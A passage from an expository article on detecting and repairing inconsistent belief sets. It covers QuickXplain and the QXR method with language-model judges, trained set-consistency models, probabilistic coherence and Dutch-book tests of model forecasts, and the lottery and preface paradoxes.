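| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | no | drop 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | yes | keep 2 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6 | no | drop 3 |
| 2 | yes | it needs something from 4–6 |
| 2, 5, 6 | yes | keep 4 |
| 2, 4 | yes | it needs 5 or 6 |
| 2, 4, 6 | no | drop 5, keep 6 |

Nine questions isolate claims 2, 4 and 6. On such a short list this is no bargain, since removing claims one at a time would take seven questions. Halving pays off on longer lists. *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011) gives the worst case as 2k(log(n/k) + 1) questions for a conflict of k claims among n. With logarithms to base 2 and a three-way conflict, that comes to:

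| Claims in the list | QuickXplain, at worst | One at a time | Every pair | Every triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| 30 | 26 | 31 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 1,001 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

QuickXplain's advantage depends on the conflict being small. For a ten-claim conflict in a list of 30, QuickXplain needs about 52 questions in the worst case, while removing claims one at a time still takes 31.

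He and colleagues also show a limit on how much the search can improve. If a list of 30 claims contains a single conflict, among exactly three of them, those three could be any of 4,060 combinations. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so no method can always find the conflict with fewer than 12 questions.

### From conflicts to repairs

Once we know the conflicts, we need to choose which claims to remove. A hitting set is a group of claims that includes at least one member of every minimal inconsistent set. Removing a hitting set always restores consistency, because any remaining inconsistency would contain a minimal inconsistent set that the group had missed. Removing a group that isn't a hitting set leaves at least one minimal inconsistent set intact. The smallest repair is therefore the smallest hitting set. Reiter, in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*,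 used the same idea to work out which parts of a faulty device could explain its behaviour.

He and colleagues combine these tools in a system called QXR, short for Query-eXplain-and-Repair, with a language model as the judge:

1. Ask the model whether the claims are consistent, and stop if they are.
2. If they are not, use QuickXplain to isolate a minimal conflict.
3. Remove a small hitting set for the conflicts found in this round.
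4. Return to the first step with the claims that remain.

In the dinner example, QXR would remove claim 2, 4 or 6, ask about the other five claims, and stop after ten questions.

Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, so QXR uses a greedy method that repeatedly picks the claim involved in the most unresolved conflicts. For ten conflicts, this removes at most about 3.3 times as many claims as necessary. The guarantee covers only the conflicts that QXR processes together. QXR can divide a list into "scopes", such as all the claims about one event, and find a conflict in each before it removes anything. In the experiments, however, the whole list was one scope, so each round produced a single conflict, and any one of its claims was a hitting set. If Eli's two claims were added to the list, QXR might remove "Dana ate the soup" in one round and "Eli ate the soup" in the next,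 even though removing the general claim would have resolved both conflicts.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the size of the conflicts and the logarithm of the length of the list. A list of 28 claims with four separate conflicting pairs takes about 80 questions in the worst case, and most of them cover only part of the list.

### Does it beat asking once?

The obvious alternative is to show a model the whole list and ask for the largest consistent subset. He and colleagues compared the two methods on lists that they assembled from fact-checking datasets. Their VitaminC lists have 24 to 32 claims, with two to six planted contradictions that differ from true claims by small edits. Their FEVER lists average 34 claims and mix supported and refuted claims with the evidence. The scores are again F1, this time combining the share of kept claims that belong in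 the correct answer (precision) with the share of the correct answer that the method kept (recall):

| Model | VitaminC, asked once | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, asked once | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.915 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
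| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.739 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.976 |

QXR scored higher in every case except Claude Opus 4.6 on FEVER, where the direct method of asking once did better. The direct method usually failed by removing too many claims. On VitaminC, Sonnet 4.5 used this way kept almost no claims that it should have removed, but it kept only 62% of those it should have kept. With QXR, it kept 96% of them.

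On average, a VitaminC list needs only about four deletions out of 28 claims, so a program that returned the list unchanged would score about 0.92. Six of the seven models scored lower than this baseline when asked once. QXR's scores of 0.96 to 0.98 are higher than the baseline, but the gain is smaller than its gain over asking most of the models directly.

The largest gain, from 0.611 to 0.976 for Opus 4.6, is also the hardest to interpret. The model's direct answers had a precision of 0.654, while claims picked at random would have a precision of about 0.86, so removing too many claims would not explain the low precision. The model had to copy out every claim in full, and some responses may have scored zero because they did not match the original wording. He and colleagues suggest instead that VitaminC's contradictions are subtle enough to make direct repair hard even for frontier models.

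Small differences in score mean little, because scores shifted when plain direct asking was repeated on part of VitaminC: Sonnet 3.7's fell from 0.912 to 0.806 and Sonnet 4's rose from 0.915 to 0.958. More elaborate prompts, such as telling the model to reason step by step, did not reliably stop models from removing too much.

Every conflict planted in VitaminC is between two claims, so a perfect pairwise judge could find them all. The gains on that dataset show the value of a systematic search, but they don't test whether QXR finds conflicts among three or more claims. FEVER is a somewhat better test, because a refuted claim can conflict with several pieces of evidence taken together. Its conflicts also overlap more often, which may partly explain why QXR did worse than Opus 4.6 there. If one false claim contradicts three pieces of evidence, a system that repairs one conflict at a time can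 delete all the evidence and keep the false claim.

A third test used RAMDocs, a set of questions for which a search returns conflicting passages. QXR did better than direct asking for four of five models. For Sonnet 4.5, direct asking scored slightly higher, at 0.882 against 0.870.

### Training a model to judge whole sets

QXR uses a general-purpose model to judge whether statements are consistent. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a small model, SC-Energy, specifically for this task. It reads all the statements at once and returns a single number, the "energy", which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. A set is classified as inconsistent if its energy is above a chosen threshold.

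Each training pair consists of a consistent set of statements and a copy made inconsistent by changing one or two of them. The inconsistent set's energy should be higher by at least a fixed margin, and the penalty is the amount by which it falls short. For example, if the margin is 1 and the energies are 0.3 for the consistent set and 0.8 for the inconsistent one, the difference is 0.5 and the penalty is the remaining 0.5. Because the two sets are almost identical, the model cannot do well by recognising their subject.

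Song and colleagues also merge sets to create more comparisons, for eight kinds in all. They train the model to give two merged inconsistent sets a higher energy than one alone, and to give an inconsistent set merged with a consistent one a lower energy than the inconsistent set alone. Energy therefore measures something like the concentration of conflict, whereas logically a set stays just as inconsistent when harmless statements are added. They also treat two merged consistent sets as consistent, which is reasonable for sets about unrelated pictures but isn't true in general.

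They created two datasets. Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about pictures, and every inconsistent set includes two answers that contradict each other, for example that a desk is brown and that it is pink. Set-SNLI contains sentences combined by logical rules, and only some of its inconsistent sets include a conflicting pair. One that doesn't amounts to these three claims:

- Any couple strolling along a street holding hands is walking together.
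- No couple is walking together.
- Some couple is strolling along a street holding hands, or some couple is walking together.

Song and colleagues compared SC-Energy with GPT-4o, which judged the sets either pair by pair or whole. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for consistent sets and the F1 for inconsistent ones:

| Judge | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
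| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| SC-Energy, trained on both datasets | 0.969 | 0.941 |

The gap between the first two rows is wider on Set-LConVQA than on Set-SNLI, even though every conflict in Set-LConVQA includes a contradictory pair. Conflicts that appear only among three or more beliefs therefore can't explain the gap on Set-LConVQA. Song and colleagues report that pairwise judging tends to classify sets as inconsistent, as we would expect if wrongly judging one pair contradictory is enough to make the whole set count as inconsistent. Only the Set-SNLI results can reflect the larger conflicts, and they combine those with conflicts between pairs.

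SC-Energy's high scores depend on training on similar examples. After training on only one dataset, it scored 0.508 or 0.432 on the other, no better than GPT-4o working pair by pair. Adding 200 training examples from the other dataset raised these scores to 0.914 on Set-LConVQA and 0.727 on Set-SNLI.

Song and colleagues used a third dataset, WIQA, to test a model's own beliefs. It contains questions about how one change affects another, and an extended version adds questions with opposite answers by swapping words such as "more" and "less". They asked GPT-4o each question separately and used rules to check whether its answers to related questions were consistent. Only 51.1% of the sets were. GPT-4o then classified its own sets and identified 39.2% of the inconsistent ones, while SC-Energy identified 54.8%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 59.9% and SC-Energy's was 68.7%, not far above the 51.1%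 from labelling every set consistent.

### When the judge makes mistakes

QuickXplain assumes that adding claims to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent. Rodler's *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), which published the first proof that Junker's 2004 algorithm works, relies on this assumption. The assumption always holds in logic, but a language model's answers can violate it. A model may detect a conflict among claims 2, 4 and 6 when given only those three, but miss it when they appear among 30 others. QXR would then stop after its first consistency check and keep every claim.

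A false alarm can instead make QXR delete a harmless claim. Suppose the judge wrongly calls claims 4, 5 and 6 inconsistent at the second question in the dinner example, and answers everything else correctly. QuickXplain will look for the conflict among those three claims and report all of them as a minimal inconsistent set. If QXR then deletes the harmless claim "twelve people came", it still has to find the real conflict in the next round.

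Errors like these add up because the search takes many steps. If each answer is independently right 95% of the time, all nine answers in the example are right only 63% of the time. QXR's high scores suggest that models did better than this on the test lists, or that many of their mistakes did little harm. He and colleagues propose letting the judge give a probability and asking again when it is close to the cut-off, but did not test this.

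Better models notice more contradictions. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received contradictory descriptions of where things lie on an invented map and had to either work out a spatial relation or point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 15% of cases, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. All 380 descriptions were contradictory, so the test could not reveal false alarms. Real documents are also messier than these descriptions, and *CLASH* (2026), which looks for contradictions across policy documents, cites evidence that models reading whole documents confidently pick one side of a conflict without flagging it.

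### Which claim should go?

Even a perfect judge cannot choose between repairs of the same size, such as removing any one of the three dinner claims. QXR breaks these ties with a fixed rule. He and colleagues also score all the smallest repairs equally, comparing each result with whichever one it matches best, so a system that deleted the true claim in each VitaminC contradiction and kept the false one could score a perfect 1.0.

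Weights can break ties. If each claim is weighted by the reliability of its source, the solver can look for the hitting set with the lowest total weight instead of the one with the fewest claims. Data priority can supply some of these weights by assigning high values to established facts. Where no established fact favours either side of a graph, Huntsman leaves the choice to a person.

Counting claims is especially risky when the sources copy each other. Suppose five websites list a bridge's opening year as 1932, all repeating the same mistake, and the builder's records give 1923. Each website conflicts with the records, so there are five conflicting pairs, and the smallest repair deletes the only true claim. Weighting every claim equally leads to the same result. A better weighting would treat the five copies as one source, but someone has to know that they are copies. QXR would not reliably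 choose the smallest repair. Depending on how it breaks ties, it might delete the builder's records in the first round or the five websites one after another.

He and colleagues acknowledge that automatic removal can suppress valid or minority evidence, and that an apparent inconsistency may be a legitimate disagreement or a difference in how specific the sources are. QXR can also return a list of the conflicts it found, which may be more useful than the repaired set. For the dinner, the list would contain only the three claims about the soup, and someone could ask Dana about them.

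## Does the same gap appear when beliefs come in degrees?

People and models are often unsure, and a number can describe their state better than a yes or no. A degree of belief runs from 0 (certain that a proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Degrees of belief are probabilistically coherent if there is one probability distribution over possible situations that matches them all, so that each degree of belief equals the total probability of the situations where the proposition is true. If every degree of belief is 1, coherence is the same as joint satisfiability.

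Checking pairs leaves the same gap as before. Suppose that a train arrives only once, and someone has these degrees of belief:

- The train arrives at 8: 0.5
- The train arrives at 9: 0.5
- The train arrives at 10: 0.5

The first two probabilities add up to 1, which is coherent because the train could be certain to arrive at 8 or 9, with an even chance of each. The same goes for the other two pairs. But all three add up to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 1. Any two of these probabilities leave a probability of 0 for the third claim.

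Checking larger groups of beliefs doesn't close the gap. If someone gives each of eleven mutually exclusive claims a probability of 0.1, any ten of the probabilities are coherent because they add up to 1, but all eleven are incoherent because they add up to 1.1.

### Looking for one distribution

The full test is called probabilistic satisfiability. We list the possible situations, treat the probability of each as an unknown, and look for values that are never negative, add up to 1 and reproduce every degree of belief. For the train, let a, b and c be the probabilities of an arrival at 8, 9 and 10, and let d be the probability of anything else. The beliefs require a = b = c = 0.5, so a + b + c + d = 1 only if d = −0.5. Since d can't be negative, no distribution fits.

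This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly if the list of unknowns is manageable. But the list of situations doubles with each additional unrelated yes/no fact, so it is often too long. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a ladder of checks that goes from pairs to triples and eventually to the whole set. For any fixed group size, the work grows only as a power of the number of propositions, but the full check is NP-hard. Each step finds every violation found by earlier steps and can find new ones.

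### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the believer's own probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, explain the usual assumption that someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay up to 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The person with the train beliefs would buy all three tickets for 1.50 and get back at most 1, losing at least 0.50 no matter when the train arrives. With only two of the tickets, the person would pay 1 and might get 1 back, so a loss is not guaranteed.

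The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that degrees of belief are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure incoherence. A linear program finds the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake. To make the degrees of belief coherent, at least one must change by at least this amount, and none needs to change by more. In the train example, the best repair lowers each 0.5 to 1/3, a change of 1/6, which equals the guaranteed profit.

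Incoherent degrees of belief are also needlessly inaccurate, which matters even if nobody bets on them. Suppose we score the three train beliefs by their squared distance from the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). If the train arrives at 8, the original beliefs have a total error of 0.75, while three beliefs of 1/3 have an error of about 0.67. The repaired beliefs also have a lower error if the train arrives at any other time or not at all. As with full belief, though, coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

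A bettor can also make a Dutch book by trading before and after a forecaster learns more, if the forecaster's current probabilities differ from the average of those it expects to have afterward. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) puts the largest guaranteed loss at D/(1 + D) of initial wealth, where D is the largest difference between the current and expected average probabilities for any event. A difference of 0.25 would allow a loss of 20%.

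### How well do the claims support each other?

Philosophers also use "coherence" for the degree to which propositions support one another. Measures of coherence in this sense start with a probability distribution, so they apply only to numbers that are already coherent in the first sense.

Tomoji Shogenji proposed one of the simplest in *Is Coherence Truth-Conducive?* (1999). It divides the probability that all the propositions are true by what that probability would be if they were independent:

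P(A and B and C) / (P(A) × P(B) × P(C))

A ratio above 1 means the propositions are true together more often than expected by chance, and a ratio below 1 means less often.

Other measures average the support that propositions give each other. Branden Fitelson, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Coherence* (2003), measures how strongly every group of the other propositions supports each one, on a scale from −1 (refutes it) to 1 (proves it). Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs, in *Measuring Coherence* (2007), measure the support between every pair of groups that share no members. In the version they favour, support is how much one group raises the probability of the other.

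Two fair coin tosses show why the larger groups matter. Let A be "the first coin lands heads", B "the second coin lands heads" and C "the coins match". Each has a probability of 1/2, and learning that any one is true doesn't change the probability of either of the others. But A and B together guarantee C, so all three are true with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 expected if they were independent. If C is instead "the coins differ", each pair is still independent, but the three can't all be true.

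| Measure | C: the coins match | C: the coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji's ratio for any pair | 1 | 1 |
| Shogenji's ratio for all three | 2 | 0 |
| Average support, single claims only | 0 | 0 |
| Fitelson's average | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Douven and Meijs's average | 3/16 | −3/16 |

Douven and Meijs's average covers twelve comparisons. When the coins match, the six between single claims are all 0. Any two claims raise the probability of the third from 1/2 to 1, which gives three values of 1/2. Any one claim raises the probability of the other two together from 1/4 to 1/2, which gives three values of 1/4. The twelve values total 9/4, so their average is 3/16.

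A signed graph of support and conflict would have no edges in either case. The "differ" case also shows that the two senses of coherence are different, because someone who gives each claim a probability of 0.5 has coherent degrees of belief even though the three claims can't all be true.

### Objections to these measures

Fitelson objected that Shogenji's ratio measures only the coherence of the whole set, not of the smaller groups inside it. Suppose that three claims each have a probability of 10%, and that any two are true together only when all three are, which happens 0.5% of the time. Each pair has a ratio of 0.5, which indicates conflict, but the three together have a ratio of 5, which indicates coherence.

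The ratio is also higher when witnesses agree on a more specific claim. If two witnesses both say that a card is a spade, their statements have a ratio of 4. If both say that it is the ace of spades, the ratio is 52. Fitelson thinks equivalent statements should always have the highest possible coherence. A defender of the ratio can reply that agreement on something so specific is more striking, so it isn't obvious who is right.

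Averages have the opposite weakness, because a lot of agreement can outweigh a contradiction. Suppose ten beliefs say in different words that a train is blue, an eleventh says that it isn't, and the probability that it is blue is 1/2. There are 45 supporting pairs and 10 contradictory ones, so the average support across pairs is about 0.32, even though the set is inconsistent. Averaging over all groups of beliefs also takes a lot of computation. Douven and Meijs's measure requires 57,002 comparisons for ten beliefs, and someone has to supply the probabilities for all of them.

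A more basic objection is that coherence may not indicate truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and equally reliable. These measures are therefore more useful for describing how claims fit together than for deciding which set to believe.

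### Testing models' probabilities in pairs

In 2026, several groups tested whether language models' probabilities are coherent in the first sense. Dies and colleagues, whose probe gives each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither, tested pairs. For a believed statement P and another statement x that the model does not reject, they also trained a probe on the conditional "Given x, P". In the logic they use, the conditional has the same status as P unless x is false, in which case it is "neither". They prove that the three sets of probabilities can come from one joint distribution exactly when four conditions hold:

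- The conditional is no more likely to be true than P.
- The conditional is no more likely to be false than P.
- The conditional is at least as likely to be "neither" as x is to be false.
- The conditional is no more likely to be "neither" than the sum of two probabilities: that P is "neither" and that x is false.

The test covered almost 30 million pairs, using 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions. But a pair can easily fail by a small amount. For example, it fails if the probe gives P a 1% chance of being false and gives the conditional 2%. The typical adjustment needed to meet the conditions was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

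Dies and colleagues call the probabilities approximately coherent, but point out that passing the test for every pair would not show that one distribution fits the model's whole belief system. For example, twenty mutually exclusive claims with a probability of 0.1 each need no adjustment in any pair, but their probabilities add up to 2, when the total can be at most 1.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a mild version of this problem in a real system. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items to which exactly one of three labels applied. When they asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. But when they asked about each of the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of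 the 160 items.

Jev gave each label an average probability of 0.38. Two labels add up to 0.76, which is coherent, so the total exceeds 1 only when we add the third. The bias was small, about 0.047 per label, but the total includes it three times. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, had the opposite bias. Its three probabilities, read from the first word of its answers, added up to 0.71, and its statement-and-negation pairs differed from 1 by 0.293.

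### From two answers to three

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested both pairs and triples of confidence levels, using questions that take two steps to answer. For pairs, a model should never be more confident about the whole question than about the second step with the first answer supplied, because answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right. For triples, the product rule requires confidence in the whole question to equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second given the first.

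Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and used the level of agreement as its confidence. The model broke the two-number rule on 31% of questions and deviated from the product rule by 0.257 on average. Some of these violations may be sampling noise, because two estimates based on 16 answers each can easily differ even if the underlying confidence is the same.

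When instead asked to state its confidence, the model missed the product rule by only 0.060, because it nearly always gave a number close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. On a separate set of questions, its stated confidence in rival answers to the same question added up to about 6 on average, when the total should be at most 1. A model can therefore come close to satisfying one rule by giving extreme answers, even if its confidence is incoherent.

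Good calibration would not guarantee coherence either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 0.7 confidence are correct. A model that is right 70% of the time could achieve this by assigning 0.7 confidence to every answer it produces, including two answers that exclude each other.

### Testing whole sets of forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar ran the full test on forecasts of stock returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked 15 models, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

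One set of forecasts gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one. Any two of these numbers are coherent, so pairwise checks would find no problem. But the three together are incoherent, because the third should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A bettor could therefore guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about 100 times as much. The models' accuracy differed far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

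Adding events never lowers the guaranteed profit, so a larger set may look worse simply because it is larger. To separate size from structure, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events. Some sets included every part of one of the larger events, while others spread the same number of parts across several events. Profit was higher in the more closely linked sets, by about 0.001 for events involving two stocks and 0.002 for events on two days. These increases are sizable relative to GPT-OSS-120B's original average of about 0.002.

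### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested sets of five or seven linked answers from seven frontier models. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are:

- The source is careful: 0.258
- The source is careless: 0.742
- The plant will close, if the source is careful: 0.114
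- The plant will close, if the source is careless: 0.374

By the law of total probability, the chance of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Suppose a model gives these four probabilities, but answers 0.35 when asked directly for the chance of closure. The chance that the source is careless follows from the chance that it is careful, so only four of the five answers are independent. A single probability distribution could produce any three of those four, but not all four together.

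Potash asked each question in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some questions appeared in three wordings, which made it possible to estimate how much of the gap would persist however the question was worded:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Clearly above zero? |
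|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | no |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | yes |

The average gap varied about 4.5-fold. The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap, as it was for DeepSeek, because it gives more weight to a few large failures. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's persisted across wordings, so asking again would do less to reduce Gemini's gap.

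Simpler checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1, would have missed most of these failures. Every model's probabilities for the hidden possibilities, such as careful and careless, typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. The failures appeared when the models had to combine those probabilities with others. Longer reasoning did not clearly help, and the two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens.

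Larger gaps also went with larger errors. Within each model, the rank correlation between gap and error was 0.40 to 0.62, and answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with gaps of at most 0.1. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning, since we can calculate it without knowing the truth, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the calculated answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, and the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku.

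### Can models become more coherent?

Dragonevskiy trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to avoid probabilities that would let a bettor guarantee a profit on pairs of statements, such as a statement and its negation. In the first experiment, the typical guaranteed profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but the profit on "and" statements, which involve three probabilities, barely changed, from 0.070 to 0.069. Some runs became coherent in useless ways, such as by giving everything a probability of 0.5. Rewarding accurate probabilities as well made this much less common. In that version, profit on another three-statement pattern, "A is larger than B, B is larger than C, so A is larger than C", fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. Training on pairs can therefore help with larger groups, but not reliably.

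Filbry and colleagues compared questions asked in separate chats with questions asked in one chat, where the model can see its earlier answers. They also tested how models update probabilities as evidence arrives. The models generally broke the rules of probability when updating, but did much better when they could reason and run code.

Andrews and Sarkar found that an even simpler change, asking about all 14 events in a single question, reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero for GPT-OSS-120B. But people usually ask about one event at a time, and the model then has no other answers to compare its answer with.

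## Must a rational belief set be jointly consistent?

Earlier sections treated an inconsistent belief set as a fault to find and repair. One good reason for this is that an inconsistent set must contain a falsehood. Another is that it lets us prove anything. Suppose someone believes both "the kitchen is hot" and "the kitchen is not hot". The first belief implies "the kitchen is hot or the moon is made of cheese", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. The second belief rules out the first part, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other claim.

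Many philosophers think that a rational person can knowingly hold inconsistent beliefs. They usually argue from two examples, a lottery and the preface of a book.

### The lottery

Henry Kyburg, a philosopher of probability, presented the lottery example in 1959 and published it in 1961. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, quotes a later version with a million tickets and one prize. In a simpler version with a hundred tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so it seems rational to believe of each one that it will lose. It also seems rational to believe that some ticket will win.

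These 101 beliefs cannot all be true, but any 100 of them can. If we leave out "ticket 7 loses", the others are all true if ticket 7 wins. If we leave out "some ticket wins", the others are all true if nobody gets the prize. A judge who compared all 5,050 pairs would therefore find no minus edge.

Kyburg blamed the principle that if we may accept two statements, we may also accept the statement that joins them with "and". Applying it 99 times to the beliefs about tickets gives "no ticket wins", which contradicts the belief that some ticket does. *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, describes the paradox as a clash between three principles:

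- It is rational to believe a claim exactly when its probability is above some threshold close to 1.
- If it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe both joined by "and".
- It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

### The preface

In 1964 David Makinson noticed that the preface to a mathematics textbook said some errors must remain in the book. The author had presumably believed every statement in it. But if the preface is right, at least one of those statements is wrong, so the author's beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson's 1965 paper concluded that such an author is "rational even though inconsistent".

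Suppose a book makes 200 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and errors are independent. The chance that all 200 are true is about 13%, so the author should be fairly confident that the book contains an error. The mathematician Frank Ramsey made a similar point in 1929, writing that we can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each".

A belief that ticket 7 will lose rests only on the odds, while an author has usually checked each claim. So we might avoid the lottery paradox by saying that odds alone never justify a belief, but this would not help with the preface.

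### Keeping consistency

A defender of consistency has to say which beliefs to give up. In the lottery, giving up just one makes things worse. If we drop "ticket 7 loses" and keep the rest, the remaining beliefs are consistent, but they imply that ticket 7 will win, which has a 1% chance of being true. A MaxSAT solver that looked for the smallest set of beliefs to drop could produce this result. The only way to keep "some ticket wins" and treat all the tickets alike is to suspend judgment about each of the hundred.

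Kyburg replied in 1963 that if we must suspend judgment about anything less than certain, we will have almost no beliefs about the world. Makinson adds that suspending judgment can have practical disadvantages. If a friend is spending too much on lottery tickets, we might say nothing because we have not ruled out a win.

Makinson considers three ways to restore consistency in the preface case. The author could delete the admission of error, which would be overconfident. The author could cut claims until an error became unlikely, but in the example above, keeping the risk of an error below 5% would leave only five claims. Or the author could check everything again, which is sensible until it takes too much effort. Some errors probably remain even then, and the author's beliefs are still inconsistent.

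Other defenders argue that the author never fully believed the claims, or was not justified in believing them. This seems too strict, because it would mean that a careful historian isn't justified in believing that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, merely because their book also makes many other claims.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

Another defence is that the conflicting beliefs do not belong to a single set. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, gives an example from his own life in Princeton. He used to believe three things:

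- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The nearby railroad runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railroad are roughly parallel.

Any two of these beliefs can be true together, so the signed graph has only plus edges, even though all three cannot be true. Lewis says that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The first belief was in one fragment, the second in another, and the third in both. No fragment contained all three, so he never drew absurd conclusions from them. When he noticed the conflict, he decided that both run northeast–southwest.

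*Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai 2025) uses the same idea to argue that someone who writes a modest preface is not inconsistent. Suppose Anna has written a history book. If she is an ordinary human, her beliefs are fragmented, and the demand that all of them be consistent does not apply to her. If she has unlimited memory and reasoning power, she can keep every claim and its justification in mind, so she has no reason to expect an error. Lai compares her to someone whose book makes only two claims, who would find it absurd to add such a preface.

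Neither half of this argument is fully convincing. The first half may excuse Anna, but her beliefs still cannot all be true. The second half assumes that perfect memory would remove her doubts, but she could remember every source and still know that historical sources are sometimes wrong. The number of claims alone can explain the contrast with a two-claim book. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, a book with two claims has about a 2% chance of containing an error, and a book with 200 has about an 87% chance.

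Fragmentation fits Lewis's case better than Anna's. Lewis had not noticed the conflict in his beliefs, and he revised them once he did. Anna knows about the conflict in hers, and thinking harder gives her no reason to drop any particular claim.

### Giving up "and"

Kyburg kept all the lottery beliefs and rejected the rule that we must also believe their conjunction. He jokingly called insistence on this rule "conjunctivitis". Makinson suggests a compromise that lets us join beliefs with "and", but only sparingly, because each step can lose some probability. He calls such a rule "lossy", like image compression that loses a little detail each time.

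The loss has a limit. The chance that a joined statement is false is never more than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. If ten claims each have a 1% chance of being false, the statement that all ten are true has at most a 10% chance of being false. The lottery reaches this limit, because two tickets cannot both win:

| Beliefs about tickets joined | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
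| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0% |

This also answers the worry that an inconsistent believer can prove anything. To derive from the lottery beliefs that the moon is made of cheese, we would first have to combine all hundred beliefs about tickets, and the combined statement would become too improbable to accept long before we finished. Someone who never combined beliefs would avoid this risk but miss many useful conclusions. For example, to conclude that we will catch a train, we may need to combine beliefs about when it leaves and how long the walk takes.

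In 2004, David Christensen defended the related view that logic constrains our degrees of belief, through the rules of probability, but that full beliefs do not have to be consistent. In the lottery, someone can be 99% confident that each ticket will lose and certain that one will win. These degrees of belief are coherent because they match the probabilities of a fair draw.

In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson finds this kind of response more plausible than insisting on consistency, but objects that it gives up on finding any coherence requirement for full beliefs. Most people would say that someone who believes both "the train is blue" and "the train is not blue" has made a mistake, and a theory of full belief should explain why.

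### Counting mistakes

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson propose a requirement that is weaker than consistency. They start by imagining ideal verdicts, which accept every truth and reject every falsehood. They then count the mistakes that a person's actual verdicts would contain in each possible situation. Joint consistency requires that there be at least one situation with no mistakes. Easwaran and Fitelson require less:

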